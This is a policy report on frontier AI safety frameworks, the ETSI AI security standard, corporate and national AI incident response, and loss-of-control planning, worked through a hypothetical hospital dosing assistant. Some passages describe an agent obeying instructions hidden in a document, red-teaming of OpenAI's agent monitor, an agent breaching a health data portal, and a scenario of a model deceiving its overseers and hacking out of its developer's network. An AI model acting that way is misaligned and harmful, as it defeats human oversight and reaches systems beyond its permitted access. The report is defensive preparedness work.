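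The two companies' lists of dangers also differ. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed its references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing but had never given a formal threshold. Six months later, OpenAI put a model in its highest category for the same danger. Anthropic may have good reasons, such as doubting that hacking would cause a catastrophe, but Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy. Without a cyber threshold from Anthropic, customers and regulators have nothing to compare with OpenAI's.

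### A security baseline for AI systems

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, adopted EN 304 223, a cybersecurity standard for AI, in December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026. ETSI (2026) presents it as a response to attacks that ordinary software standards don't cover, such as data poisoning and instructions hidden in documents. The standard covers any AI system intended for deployment, from a shop's chatbot to a frontier model, but not systems that academics build purely for research.

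ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) lists the 13 principles, which follow the life cycle of a system. The last column gives examples for the dosing assistant.

| Phase | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats. 2. Design for security as well as function. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility. | The assistant can read only the records it needs |
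| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. | The vendor reruns its own tests on the model it buys |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected. | Doctors learn what the assistant must not be used for |
| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. | The vendor looks into a sudden change in suggested doses |
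| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. | The vendor deletes patients' records from old test sets |

The UK government wrote its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) as a basis for the standard, which has the same 13 principles. The code divides the work among three main groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it, and data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. The model's maker and the vendor would both be developers. The hospital would be a system operator, and its pharmacy, which maintains the drug list, would be a data custodian.

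All three groups must train staff and keep an inventory of assets. Developers are responsible for most of the documentation. They must record where public training data came from so that they can check whether a known poisoning attack affected it. They must also publish a digital fingerprint of each model component they supply so that the vendor can confirm that nobody has altered it. If a developer can't fix a threat, it must tell the operators, who must tell the users. Operators must test a system with the developer's help before deployment, and warn users before updating a model.

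The code also includes some emergency planning. Developers and operators must each write, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan. Operators must adapt their disaster plans to attacks on AI, and should be able to restore the system to a known good state. A hospital that follows this advice would keep an earlier copy of its drug list in case someone tampers with the current one.

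The code is less clear about "affected entities", which it defines as people and technologies *not* directly affected by an AI system. Read literally, this excludes a patient who gets a wrong dose. It is probably a drafting error.

Like most AI standards, the code prescribes processes without setting numerical thresholds. Operators choose controls according to their own risk tolerance, and the code only recommends using independent security testers. It requires "proportionate" protection for confidential weights. RAND's levels are more useful to a frontier developer because each one specifies which attackers the security should stop. But a small vendor could never afford defences against foreign intelligence services, so the code's 13 principles, which it can follow, are more useful to it.

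EN 304 223 is voluntary. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI has a companion document on how to assess compliance, but complying with the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Who checks the developers

Developers do most of the checking themselves. One goal in Anthropic's Roadmap was to build an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The system had to find at least as much as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, but it had published the test in advance, so it couldn't weaken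 it unnoticed.

Outside evaluators sometimes find mistakes that a company has missed. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR found provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and coarse questions, among other problems. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which allows for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, drops the complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence but still finds the same gap in the argument.

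In October METR published reviews of Anthropic's August report. It also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A company checking only its own work would probably have missed some of them.

These evaluators depend on the companies for access. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and the report's public version leaves out a significant amount. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers. The EU code gives evaluators a stronger position. Developers who sign it must generally give enough independent evaluators free access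 to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, and their policies must normally let them publish within 30 working days.

An evaluator tries to find out what a model can do, while an auditor compares what a company did with what it promised or what the law requires. If a company's framework sets a threshold too high, the company can still pass an audit without fault. The annual audits in Illinois will therefore be only as useful as the rules the auditors apply, and the auditors will need enough technical knowledge to recognise a badly designed test. Licensing can help keep out unqualified auditors. Amodei has proposed a federal law under which government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block both releases and internal use.

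On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord may still have some effect, because a company would find it embarrassing to dismiss its auditor for an unwelcome finding. Investors and insurers could also ask to see the auditor's report.

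Many governments would struggle to do the checking themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, compares public information on 24 countries. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at evaluating models, verifying companies' claims and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy models and what permissions the models receive.

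### Should the industry write its own standards?

Anthropic argues that company policies force a company to treat safeguards as a condition for launching a model. It credits its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with making it build better classifiers. It also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safeguards. As evidence, it can cite the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the laws in California, New York and the EU that built on them.

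Another advantage of company policies is speed. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy in less than three years, while the first harmonised standard under the AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's request to listing. Williams and Freund welcome the revisions because they doubt that current frameworks will suit future models. Developers also see a model's abilities months before anyone else.

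Critics reply that a company can use the same flexibility to move a threshold as its models get close to it. Anthropic removed the junior-researcher threshold two weeks after conceding that it was hard to rule out that a model had reached it. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, since a comprehensive rewrite takes far longer than two weeks to prepare. But when the same company writes the rule and decides when to change it, outsiders can't tell whether it is applying what it has learned or retreating from a commitment. Williams and Freund describe this as Anthropic "grading its own homework", and want it to help build independent organisations that could do the assessments.

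Calvin objects that companies also try to shape the laws that would constrain them. He criticised Anthropic for sharing a draft bill with Congress that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules and make it very hard for the government to block a model. Zhang and colleagues note that state AI laws are generally safe from federal interference unless Congress acts, so such a bill could undo much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Amodei answered by listing decisions that had downsides for Anthropic, including supporting SB 53 and delaying a model called Mythos. The blogger who recorded the exchange accepts that the downsides were real, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice.

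The two sides agree on more than this dispute suggests. Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause pledge was that one company can't bear the burden of caution alone, which is also the usual argument for compulsory rules. Williams and Freund think this reasoning should have led Anthropic to push harder for regulation, and by November Amodei was asking for mandatory testing. A regulator would face the same ambiguous biology tests as the companies, but it would not lose sales by deciding that a model had crossed a threshold.

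## Emergency plans inside companies, 2024 to 2026

Capability thresholds govern what a developer does before a model causes harm. A company also needs an emergency plan for when its product is giving customers wrong answers. Several organisations have published voluntary guides to writing one since 2024.

In 2024, In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, produced a guidebook whose main requirement is that every AI system have a "short-term containment plan" before launch (Brennen 2026, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*). The plan specifies what to do with the system after an incident while engineers look for the cause, which can take weeks.

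OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, wrote its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) for security staff who know little about generative AI. TC260's guide followed in September 2025, with ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases of work. A month later, an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which adds a matrix of roles and a set of "playbooks", or step-by-step instructions for particular kinds of attack. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), added two measures of how well a company can respond: whether staff can see what an AI system is doing, and whether they can limit it.

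The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, began work on an international guideline in December 2025. ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026), dated 24 August, came from China's industry ministry, two Chinese companies and a South Korean university, so any final guideline may well resemble TC260's guide.

### Where ordinary incident plans fall short

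A company may already have a plan for hacked or crashed computers, perhaps based on NIST's SP 800-61. Much of that plan also applies to AI systems, and both CoSAI and the Japanese institute build on the NIST guide. But AI systems behave differently in several ways that matter in an emergency.

Ordinary software usually repeats a fault when given the same input, but a language model may not. Suppose the dosing assistant gives a wrong answer for one patient's data once in 500 attempts. An engineer who enters the same data 100 times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82) and might close the case. She would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

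Causes are harder to find because the model, its data and outside services all affect the answer, and different companies often supply them. In a scenario from the AI Safety Institute, a company's warehouse starts shipping goods in the middle of the night because an AI agent has read a report containing hidden instructions. The developer insists the model is normal, the agent's supplier calls the command unexpected, and the investigation stalls.

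The severity of a fault also depends on what people use the output for, so a security team can't judge how serious a wrong drug dose is without asking a pharmacist.

The usual responses to an incident can also do harm. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, describes what his team at Amazon's cloud business sees when customers improvise. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can corrupt data that other systems rely on, and returning to an earlier model can break services built on the newer one. In these cases, containment does more damage than the attacker because nobody had worked out which parts of the business depended on the system.

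AI incidents often involve no attacker. In-Q-Tel helped analyse 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, and Brennen reports that 95% were unintentional. Those incidents predate ChatGPT, and companies have reasons not to disclose break-ins, so the true share of attacks may be higher now. But a plan that begins with looking for an intruder would have helped little in most of these cases.

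### Scope and inventory

A plan first needs to define an incident, since staff won't report what they don't recognise. Brennen's definition covers undesirable or unexpected behaviour of an AI system that causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, directly or indirectly. Because it includes potential harm, it also covers near misses. The AI Safety Institute notes that staff may at first mistake an AI incident for an ordinary security problem and discover the AI's role only later, so the general help desk needs the definition too.

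Incident categories help staff find the right instructions. TC260 took its ten categories from an existing national standard for security incidents. They include harmful content, data incidents and cyberattacks, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). The national standard also covers accidents, with categories for equipment failures and operating mistakes.

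CoSAI sorts security incidents into five groups: data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. Nearly all of its examples involve an attacker, as do its six sample playbooks, which cover threats such as poisoned training data and instructions hidden in documents. One exception is "rogue agentic AI", illustrated by an agent that closes a curtain when the user only said thanks. The data group covers poisoning, leaks and tampering. If the vendor of the dosing assistant accidentally deleted part of a dose table, the closest match would be tampering, and the team would start looking for an attacker. A hospital would do better to start from the broader list in CoSAI's summary, which includes unexpected or harmful outputs and gradual loss of accuracy.

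The plan also needs an inventory. CoSAI wants a record of every model in use, with its owner, data, risks and importance to the business. The Japanese institute recommends a "software bill of materials" for AI, which the G7 countries' cybersecurity group has proposed. This machine-readable list would cover models, datasets, licences and infrastructure. It would show where each part came from, but not how the system behaves when running.

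Saul adds the accounts and digital keys that AI systems use to log in to other software. Companies often leave these out. If someone steals a key that isn't on any list, the response team can't tell what the thief can reach or which services will fail when the team cancels it.

For the dosing assistant, the inventory might fit on two pages. It would list the model version, the version and date of every dose table, the access keys for patients' records, the wards that use the assistant, and the vendor's 24-hour phone number.

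### Who may stop the system

CoSAI's matrix distinguishes the person accountable for a decision from the people who carry it out.

| Task | Accountable | Does the work | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander | AI engineer | | Legal, communications |
| Investigate the fault | AI engineer | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal, communications |
| Take the model offline | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal | Communications |
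| Speak to outsiders | Legal | Communications | Incident commander | AI engineer |
| Write the final report | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal, communications | |

The matrix puts one person, the commander, in charge of stopping the model, which avoids confusion like that at Three Mile Island. But the commander has to consult the lawyers first, which could take an hour at three in the morning. CoSAI presents the matrix as an example to adapt, and a hospital should change it to let the commander switch the assistant off before calling the lawyers. The matrix also has no role for the people who use the system, although a nurse or pharmacist will probably see a wrong dose before any engineer does.

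Saul suggests that companies work out in advance how much each way of containing an incident would harm the business, and use that to decide who may approve it. The nurse in charge might be allowed to switch the assistant off on her own ward, the senior doctor on duty could switch it off across the hospital, and the vendor's duty engineer could switch it off for all customers. Staff would then not have to find a director at night to approve a step that takes up a few hours of doctors' time.

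Brennen lists nine topics that a company's policy should cover, including who decides, who is accountable, how staff should reproduce and verify a reported fault, and when to watch a problem rather than interrupt it. A security team may want to observe an intruder for a day to learn what they are after. But if the fault is wrong drug doses, the policy should rule out watching, because patients would keep receiving them.

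### Warning signs and severity

CoSAI recommends recording every prompt and answer, the model version, the documents the system retrieved and the tools it used. Software can then look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in requests or a gradual change in the answers. TC260's guide also calls for automatic alerts and keyword libraries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. Keyword libraries can catch forbidden content, but they miss errors such as a wrong dose because the text contains no suspicious words.

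A template for public agencies from the City of San José, California, lists events that staff must report if those events may have caused or nearly caused harm. They include falling accuracy, suspected bias and a failure of human oversight. A failure of oversight is easy to overlook, but if the hospital's pharmacists have stopped checking the assistant's suggestions, that is worth reporting even before a patient receives a wrong dose.

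Users can also reveal a problem without reporting it. If doctors normally change 16 of the assistant's 200 daily suggestions and one day they change 40, something is probably wrong. The vendor can count these changes automatically, but the count becomes less useful as doctors come to trust the assistant and stop checking its suggestions closely.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that severity under TC260's guide depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. The December 2024 draft named the four levels "particularly severe", "severe", "moderate" and "general". Companies must report incidents of Level 3 and above immediately. Chinese emergency plans normally use Level 1 for the most severe incidents, so this requirement would cover all but the mildest ones.

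These criteria suit a national regulator better than a hospital. Kidney damage in three patients would rank low on a scale based on business losses and effects on society. CoSAI adds the impact on patients or customers and the "blast radius", meaning how much the incident affects. A hospital could keep the four levels but define them by the worst plausible harm, because waiting for actual injuries would delay the response.

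| Level | Example for the dosing assistant | First action |
|---|---|---|
| General | A doctor corrects one wrong suggestion, and there is no pattern | Record it and review it within a week |
| Moderate | Several similar errors that could cause minor harm | Block the affected drugs and call the vendor |
| Severe | A pattern that could seriously injure patients | Switch the assistant off throughout the hospital |
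| Particularly severe | A patient dies, or the same dangerous fault appears in several hospitals | The vendor suspends the assistant everywhere |

### Containment, from narrow to wide

CoSAI lists many ways to contain an AI incident, and they differ mainly in how much of the service they interrupt. The table shows how the main ones apply to the dosing assistant.

| Measure | What changes in the hospital | What could go wrong |
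|---|---|---|
| Block one kind of request | The assistant gives no suggestions for one drug | The fault may affect other drugs |
| Require approval | A pharmacist checks every suggestion | Overloaded pharmacists miss errors |
| Disconnect a data source | The assistant stops using one dose table | The model may guess instead |
| Return to an earlier version | Last week's model or data comes back | So do last week's faults |
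| Switch it off in one place | One ward calculates its own doses | Other wards remain exposed |
| Switch it off everywhere | All doctors calculate their own doses | They are slower and make mistakes of their own |

The AI Safety Institute wants companies to be able to isolate the smallest possible part of a system, so that the rest can keep working. It sorts systems into four groups by whether staff can see what a system is doing and whether they can control it. Ideally they can do both. If they can do neither, the situation is "unmanaged", the most dangerous of the four. If they can see a fault but can't intervene, they can only watch it spread. If they can intervene but can't see the cause, they tend to shut down too much.

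The institute treats an unnecessarily wide shutdown as a failure. That is fair for a warehouse or a sales department, but a wide shutdown can be the right decision in a hospital. Doctors who don't know why the assistant is wrong can't know which suggestions to trust, and an overdose may be irreversible. They should therefore start with the widest measure and restore parts of the service as they learn more. Starting with the narrowest measure makes sense when a fault causes only inconvenience.

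The hospital must be able to manage without the assistant for as long as the investigation takes. A fallback that depends on pharmacists agreeing to stay late may work for an afternoon but not for three weeks.

### Evidence

CoSAI recommends copying evidence before containing an incident, because containment can destroy it. The copies should include the user's prompts, the hidden instructions the company gives the model, the settings, the retrieved documents and the raw answers, which the model may never produce again. The vendor can't copy the weights of a model that runs on the developer's computers, but it can record the exact version and ask the developer to keep it.

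Nobody should wait for a copy to finish while patients receive wrong doses, so it is better to record everything automatically from the first day. Saul finds that companies often lack records of prompts, model versions and agents' decisions, and they cannot go back and collect these after an incident. The records need protection because prompts to the dosing assistant contain patients' medical details. Companies also need to keep them long enough to investigate gradual faults. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and usually takes 60 to notice such a fault, it will have lost the logs from when the fault began.

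Article 73 of the AI Act also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who repairs a dose table by overwriting it may therefore hinder the investigators and get her employer into legal trouble.

CoSAI also warns that attackers can target the AI tools investigators use to review logs. A hidden instruction that worked on the first system could also work on the one reviewing its logs.

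### Reporting deadlines

The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), notes that the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads "directly or indirectly" to certain harms. So a vendor whose AI system recommends a harmful dose can't avoid reporting just because a doctor approved it.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
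|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for widespread infringements or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
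| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident with a frontier model | State authorities | 72 hours |
| China's cyber-incident rules | Cybersecurity incident above the lowest of four levels | For critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police; for most other companies, the provincial cyberspace administration | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other companies |
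| EU Medical Device Regulation | Serious incident with a medical device | National medical device authority | 15 days; 10 days for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 days for a serious public health threat |

Article 73's reporting deadlines are upper limits. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* reproduces the text, which requires the provider to report an incident immediately after establishing that its system caused it, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The final deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that learns of an injury a week after the deployer may have a week less to report it.

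China's deadlines are much shorter, so a company there has to report before it understands what happened. Early reports are more likely to be wrong, but they give the authorities a chance to warn others. European law accepts an incomplete first report, which is meant to provide some of the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues note that reporting under the code of practice is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have one less reason to wait.

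For medical devices, the AI Act limits Article 73 reports to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and companies report injuries under the Medical Device Regulation. The Commission wants a similar arrangement for other sectors that already have equivalent rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Companies avoid reporting the same injury twice, but the AI authorities may miss a pattern across hospitals, banks and power stations that use the same model.

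A company that only uses a high-risk system should contact the provider first. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the company, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The company therefore needs a record of when it contacted the provider.

All the reports in the table go to public authorities, and none go to the other hospitals that use the same assistant, so those hospitals' contracts should require the vendor to phone them as well.

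### Recovery and review

CoSAI recommends that companies test the performance and safety of a trusted version of the service, then restore it gradually while monitoring it more closely than usual. Within one or two weeks, they should review the causes without assigning blame, then give each improvement an owner and a deadline. TC260's guide similarly calls for testing the service during recovery, and for regular evaluations and drills afterwards.

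The Japanese institute would have AI do much of this work, arguing that AI systems change too quickly for people to keep up by hand. In one of its scenarios, a company's system gives wrong instructions because somebody mislabelled its training data. A second AI searches the training records, identifies the bad examples and isolates the affected parts, and a control program restores the model before any person intervenes.

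Its scenarios are hypothetical, so they don't show that such a repair would work. An automatic repair might be acceptable for film recommendations, where a mistake does little harm. For drug doses, software could do the searching while a pharmacist decides whether the repaired system is safe, since the second AI might share the first one's errors.

### A wrong dose, hour by hour

Suppose that in October 2028 the vendor sends all 100 of its hospitals a new table of dose reductions for patients with failing kidneys. An export error has left the table blank for 12 drugs. When the assistant finds no reduction for a drug, it suggests the full dose.

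The update arrives at 02:00. The separate code that blocks excessive doses still works, but it compares each dose with the ordinary maximum, so it allows a full dose.

At 08:40, a hospital pharmacist stops two full doses for patients with failing kidneys. She normally sees such an error about once a month. Two in one day would happen by chance about once in five years, so the hospital's plan treats a second such error as a trigger. She calls the senior doctor on duty, who is the incident commander.

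At 08:55, the commander knows of no injuries, but he grades the incident "severe" because a full dose could seriously injure these patients and he doesn't know how many drugs are affected.

At 09:05 he considers blocking the assistant only for patients with kidney disease, but two cases are too few to show that everyone else is safe, so he switches it off on all wards. Doctors go back to the printed drug list, which the pharmacy updates monthly, and a pharmacist checks every order. If the assistant normally saves two minutes per suggestion, the hospital loses nearly seven hours of doctors' time a day.

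At 09:15, the commander phones the vendor and writes down the time. The hospital's computers have been recording every suggestion, along with the patient data and the versions of the model and tables. A technician copies the current dose table before the vendor can replace it.

By 09:50, five more hospitals have called the vendor about kidney patients. The same dangerous fault has now appeared in several hospitals, so the vendor raises the grade to "particularly severe" and suspends the assistant everywhere. The vendor could restore Monday's table within minutes, but the update also lowered the dose of a blood thinner after a safety warning, so the old table would bring back a dose that doctors now know to be dangerous.

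**10:30.** The hospital has checked all 60 suggestions made since 02:00, plus Monday's in case the fault is older, and found three wrong doses. The pharmacist stopped two of them, but a nurse gave the third at 07:30, before the pharmacy opened. Doctors stop the drug, test the patient's blood and tell her what happened.

**At 11:30**, the vendor compares Monday's table with Tuesday's and finds the blanks. If the other hospitals are similar, about 300 patients have had a wrong suggestion since 02:00. The vendor sends each hospital a list of the 12 drugs so that staff can find those patients.

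**14:00.** The patient's kidneys get much worse and she needs dialysis, so the incident has now caused serious harm. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the vendor must report an unexpected serious decline in health within ten days of learning of a possible serious incident. Because the same table went to 100 hospitals, the vendor should assume a serious public health threat, which it must report within two days. It sends a short first report that evening.

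The deadlines in Article 73 don't apply to this injury because the assistant is a medical device. The company that trained the model probably has nothing to report either, since the fault was in the vendor's table. The vendor still notifies that company in the morning, before the model has been ruled out as the cause, and asks it to keep the current version available.

**20:00.** The vendor has filled in the 12 blanks and kept the new dose for the blood thinner. It runs its usual 30,000 test cases and another 3,000 of patients with failing kidneys, and both sets pass. The 3,000 cases are enough to support a limit of one error in 1,000 if all the answers are right.

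The hospital keeps the assistant off that night. On Wednesday the assistant runs in the background, and a pharmacist compares its suggestions with the doses doctors chose. On Thursday one ward uses it again, and the other wards follow on Monday.

At the review a week later, the vendor agrees to reject any table with blank entries and to make the assistant refuse to suggest a dose when it finds no entry. It will also send each update to one hospital 24 hours before the others. If a fault like this one causes ten wrong suggestions a day at each hospital, sending updates to one hospital first would expose about ten patients in the first 24 hours instead of 1,000.

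### How ready companies are

Few organisations are prepared for AI failures, according to Brennen. Small companies are probably even less prepared. The Japanese institute cites a 2024 survey in which few small and medium-sized businesses had emergency procedures for security incidents of any kind. Businesses without such procedures are unlikely to have plans for AI failures.

There is also little evidence on how much the plans help. Saul reports that the customers who respond fastest to AI incidents have prepared better, but don't have more tools or bigger teams. He gives no figures, and Amazon benefits commercially when customers blame their own preparation rather than their cloud provider. His observation is still plausible, because most of the preparation he describes is gathering information that a team would otherwise have to find during the emergency.

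Rehearsals are an inexpensive way to find gaps in an emergency plan. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are using it to judge whether a video with grave international consequences is real. CoSAI recommends discussions like this every quarter, along with technical drills in which staff practise containment and measure their response times.

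A discussion can reveal that two managers each thought the other had the authority to stop the system. To find out how long stopping it takes, the hospital has to run a drill. On a quiet afternoon, it reports an invented fault and measures the time until the assistant is off on the last ward and every doctor there has found the printed drug list.

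## National emergency plans and loss of control, 2024 to 2026

A hospital can switch off its AI dosing assistant, and the vendor can suspend it for every customer, but neither can stop the general-purpose model behind it. That model may also be screening payments for banks and planning repairs for an electricity company. If it starts causing damage and its developer refuses to stop it, or no longer can, somebody needs the legal power to intervene.

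A national plan should name the official who can order an AI system to be shut down. It should also set out what evidence is enough for an order, how long the order lasts and who has to obey it. The order should bind cloud companies as well as the developer, because the model may run on a cloud company's machines, and that company can turn them off even if the developer doesn't respond.

A shutdown order may suit one sector and harm another. Suppose the health ministry wants an AI model shut down immediately because of dosing errors, but the electricity company needs four hours to return engineers to tasks the model has taken over. Each is right about its own sector and neither can overrule the other, so the state has to give one body the authority to decide who disconnects first.

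The government must also decide what to tell the public. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum essay, recommends deciding before an incident which harms would justify emergency powers, what evidence officials will publish and what they will withhold. It says officials should keep information secret only because of a specific risk, and someone should review that decision later. If the incident may have a foreign connection, the essay advises contacting the other country through a technical channel set up in advance before publicly blaming anyone. This is good advice, because a government that makes these choices during a crisis will be tempted to withhold information from the public and blame its rivals too readily.

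### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law has four phases. In the first, prevention, the authorities try to avert emergencies and prepare for them. In the second, monitoring, they watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings. The third phase is the response itself, including rescue work, and the fourth is recovery, when they rebuild what was damaged. In February 2025, the government's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas for mass monitoring and prevention. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should build technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. TC260's guide for companies uses the law's four phases.

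Zhang and colleagues point out that China's AI rules mostly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They define a catastrophe as an event with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which roughly matches the top tier in China's plan for natural disasters.

One proposal would make frontier safety frameworks compulsory and fit them into the first two phases of an emergency plan, prevention and monitoring. For prevention, a developer would publish its framework in advance. For monitoring, it would run the framework's tests at set intervals, and the results would give the authorities early warning. For example, if the threshold on a virology test is 60 points and three successive models score 35, 44 and 53, the next model will probably cross it, so officials would know to have the safeguards ready before the developer finishes training that model.

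A developer would run these tests itself, though, and would prefer a low score, whereas a river gauge usually belongs to the water authority. The warning would be more reliable if the state repeated some of the tests, which it may be able to do. Zhang and colleagues report that in November 2025 the state-affiliated academy CAICT published tests of fifteen code-writing models and rated two high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model.

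Even a reliable warning covers only half the law's phases. Once a model is causing damage, the test scores may help officials guess what it can do, but someone still has to find the model and stop it.

### The United States and Australia

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government would cope with three emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, and users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons.

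The escape begins inside a company that uses AI to speed up its own research. Its previous model made the research two to three times as fast, and the new one makes it ten times as fast. Tests suggest the new model will soon be able to deceive the scientists who oversee it and hack its way out of the company's secure network. The company keeps using the model because it fears a less careful competitor would otherwise overtake it. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in the government to contact.

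Before an AI system escapes, no customer complains and nobody outside the company gets hurt, so a government that waits for incident reports gets no warning. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with developers' employees, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. They also recommend a federal emergency unit for AI, written plans that specify what would trigger a response, and regular drills. When they wrote, the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of US disaster readiness, didn't cover AI risks.

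They ask only whether the escape is plausible enough to prepare for, and don't claim that it is likely. The scenario assumes, among other things, that AI can greatly accelerate AI research and that developers may be unable to control an agent's goals. Plausibility is a fair standard for setting up a hotline, which costs little, but too weak a standard for cutting off a country's networks.

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first federal tabletop exercise on AI, in which specialists from government and industry talked through a security incident involving an AI system. CISA used the lessons in its January 2025 *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which covers what companies should report about attacks on AI systems and how CISA shares that information. Reporting is voluntary, and the playbook gives CISA no power to order a shutdown.

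The Trump administration called for more capacity to respond to AI incidents in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It wanted standards and technical equipment for response teams, and a revision of CISA's general incident playbooks to cover AI. These steps should help more with attacks on AI systems than with the escape scenario, in which the AI system is the intruder.

Under Ortega's proposed regime, developers would report incidents within 24 hours and a government agency could coordinate containment. Afterwards, the agency could investigate the cause by testing the system extensively, examining some of its internal workings and reading the developer's technical records. It could then order every relevant developer to fix the weakness, including those that had not had an incident. Ortega borrows this from aviation, where one crash can lead to new rules for all airlines.

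The regime covers only systems that a developer has released to the public, although Ortega notes that safety cases could start earlier. As proposed, it would not detect the escape until the system was outside the company. Resident inspectors would be the better safeguard against this because they don't depend on the developer to report anything.

Campaigners in Australia have also called for a national AI crisis plan. Australia has a different problem, because the leading developers are all abroad. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the Australian government said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals. Officials could disconnect the portal, but they would have needed cooperation from OpenAI or the US government to stop the agent. An Australian plan would therefore have to concentrate on what the country controls, such as which services to disconnect,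 how to run them by hand and whom to phone overseas.

### Planning for a loss of control

In a loss of control, an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three recent publications deal specifically with this risk. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) looks for gaps in how governments and developers would detect, escalate and contain such an event. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes warning signs and levels. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) concentrates on what to do after control is lost.

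| | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Mainly developers, following protocols they have rehearsed | Criteria and benchmarks that governments and developers still have to agree on | Developers should prepare "rapid and flexible" containment |
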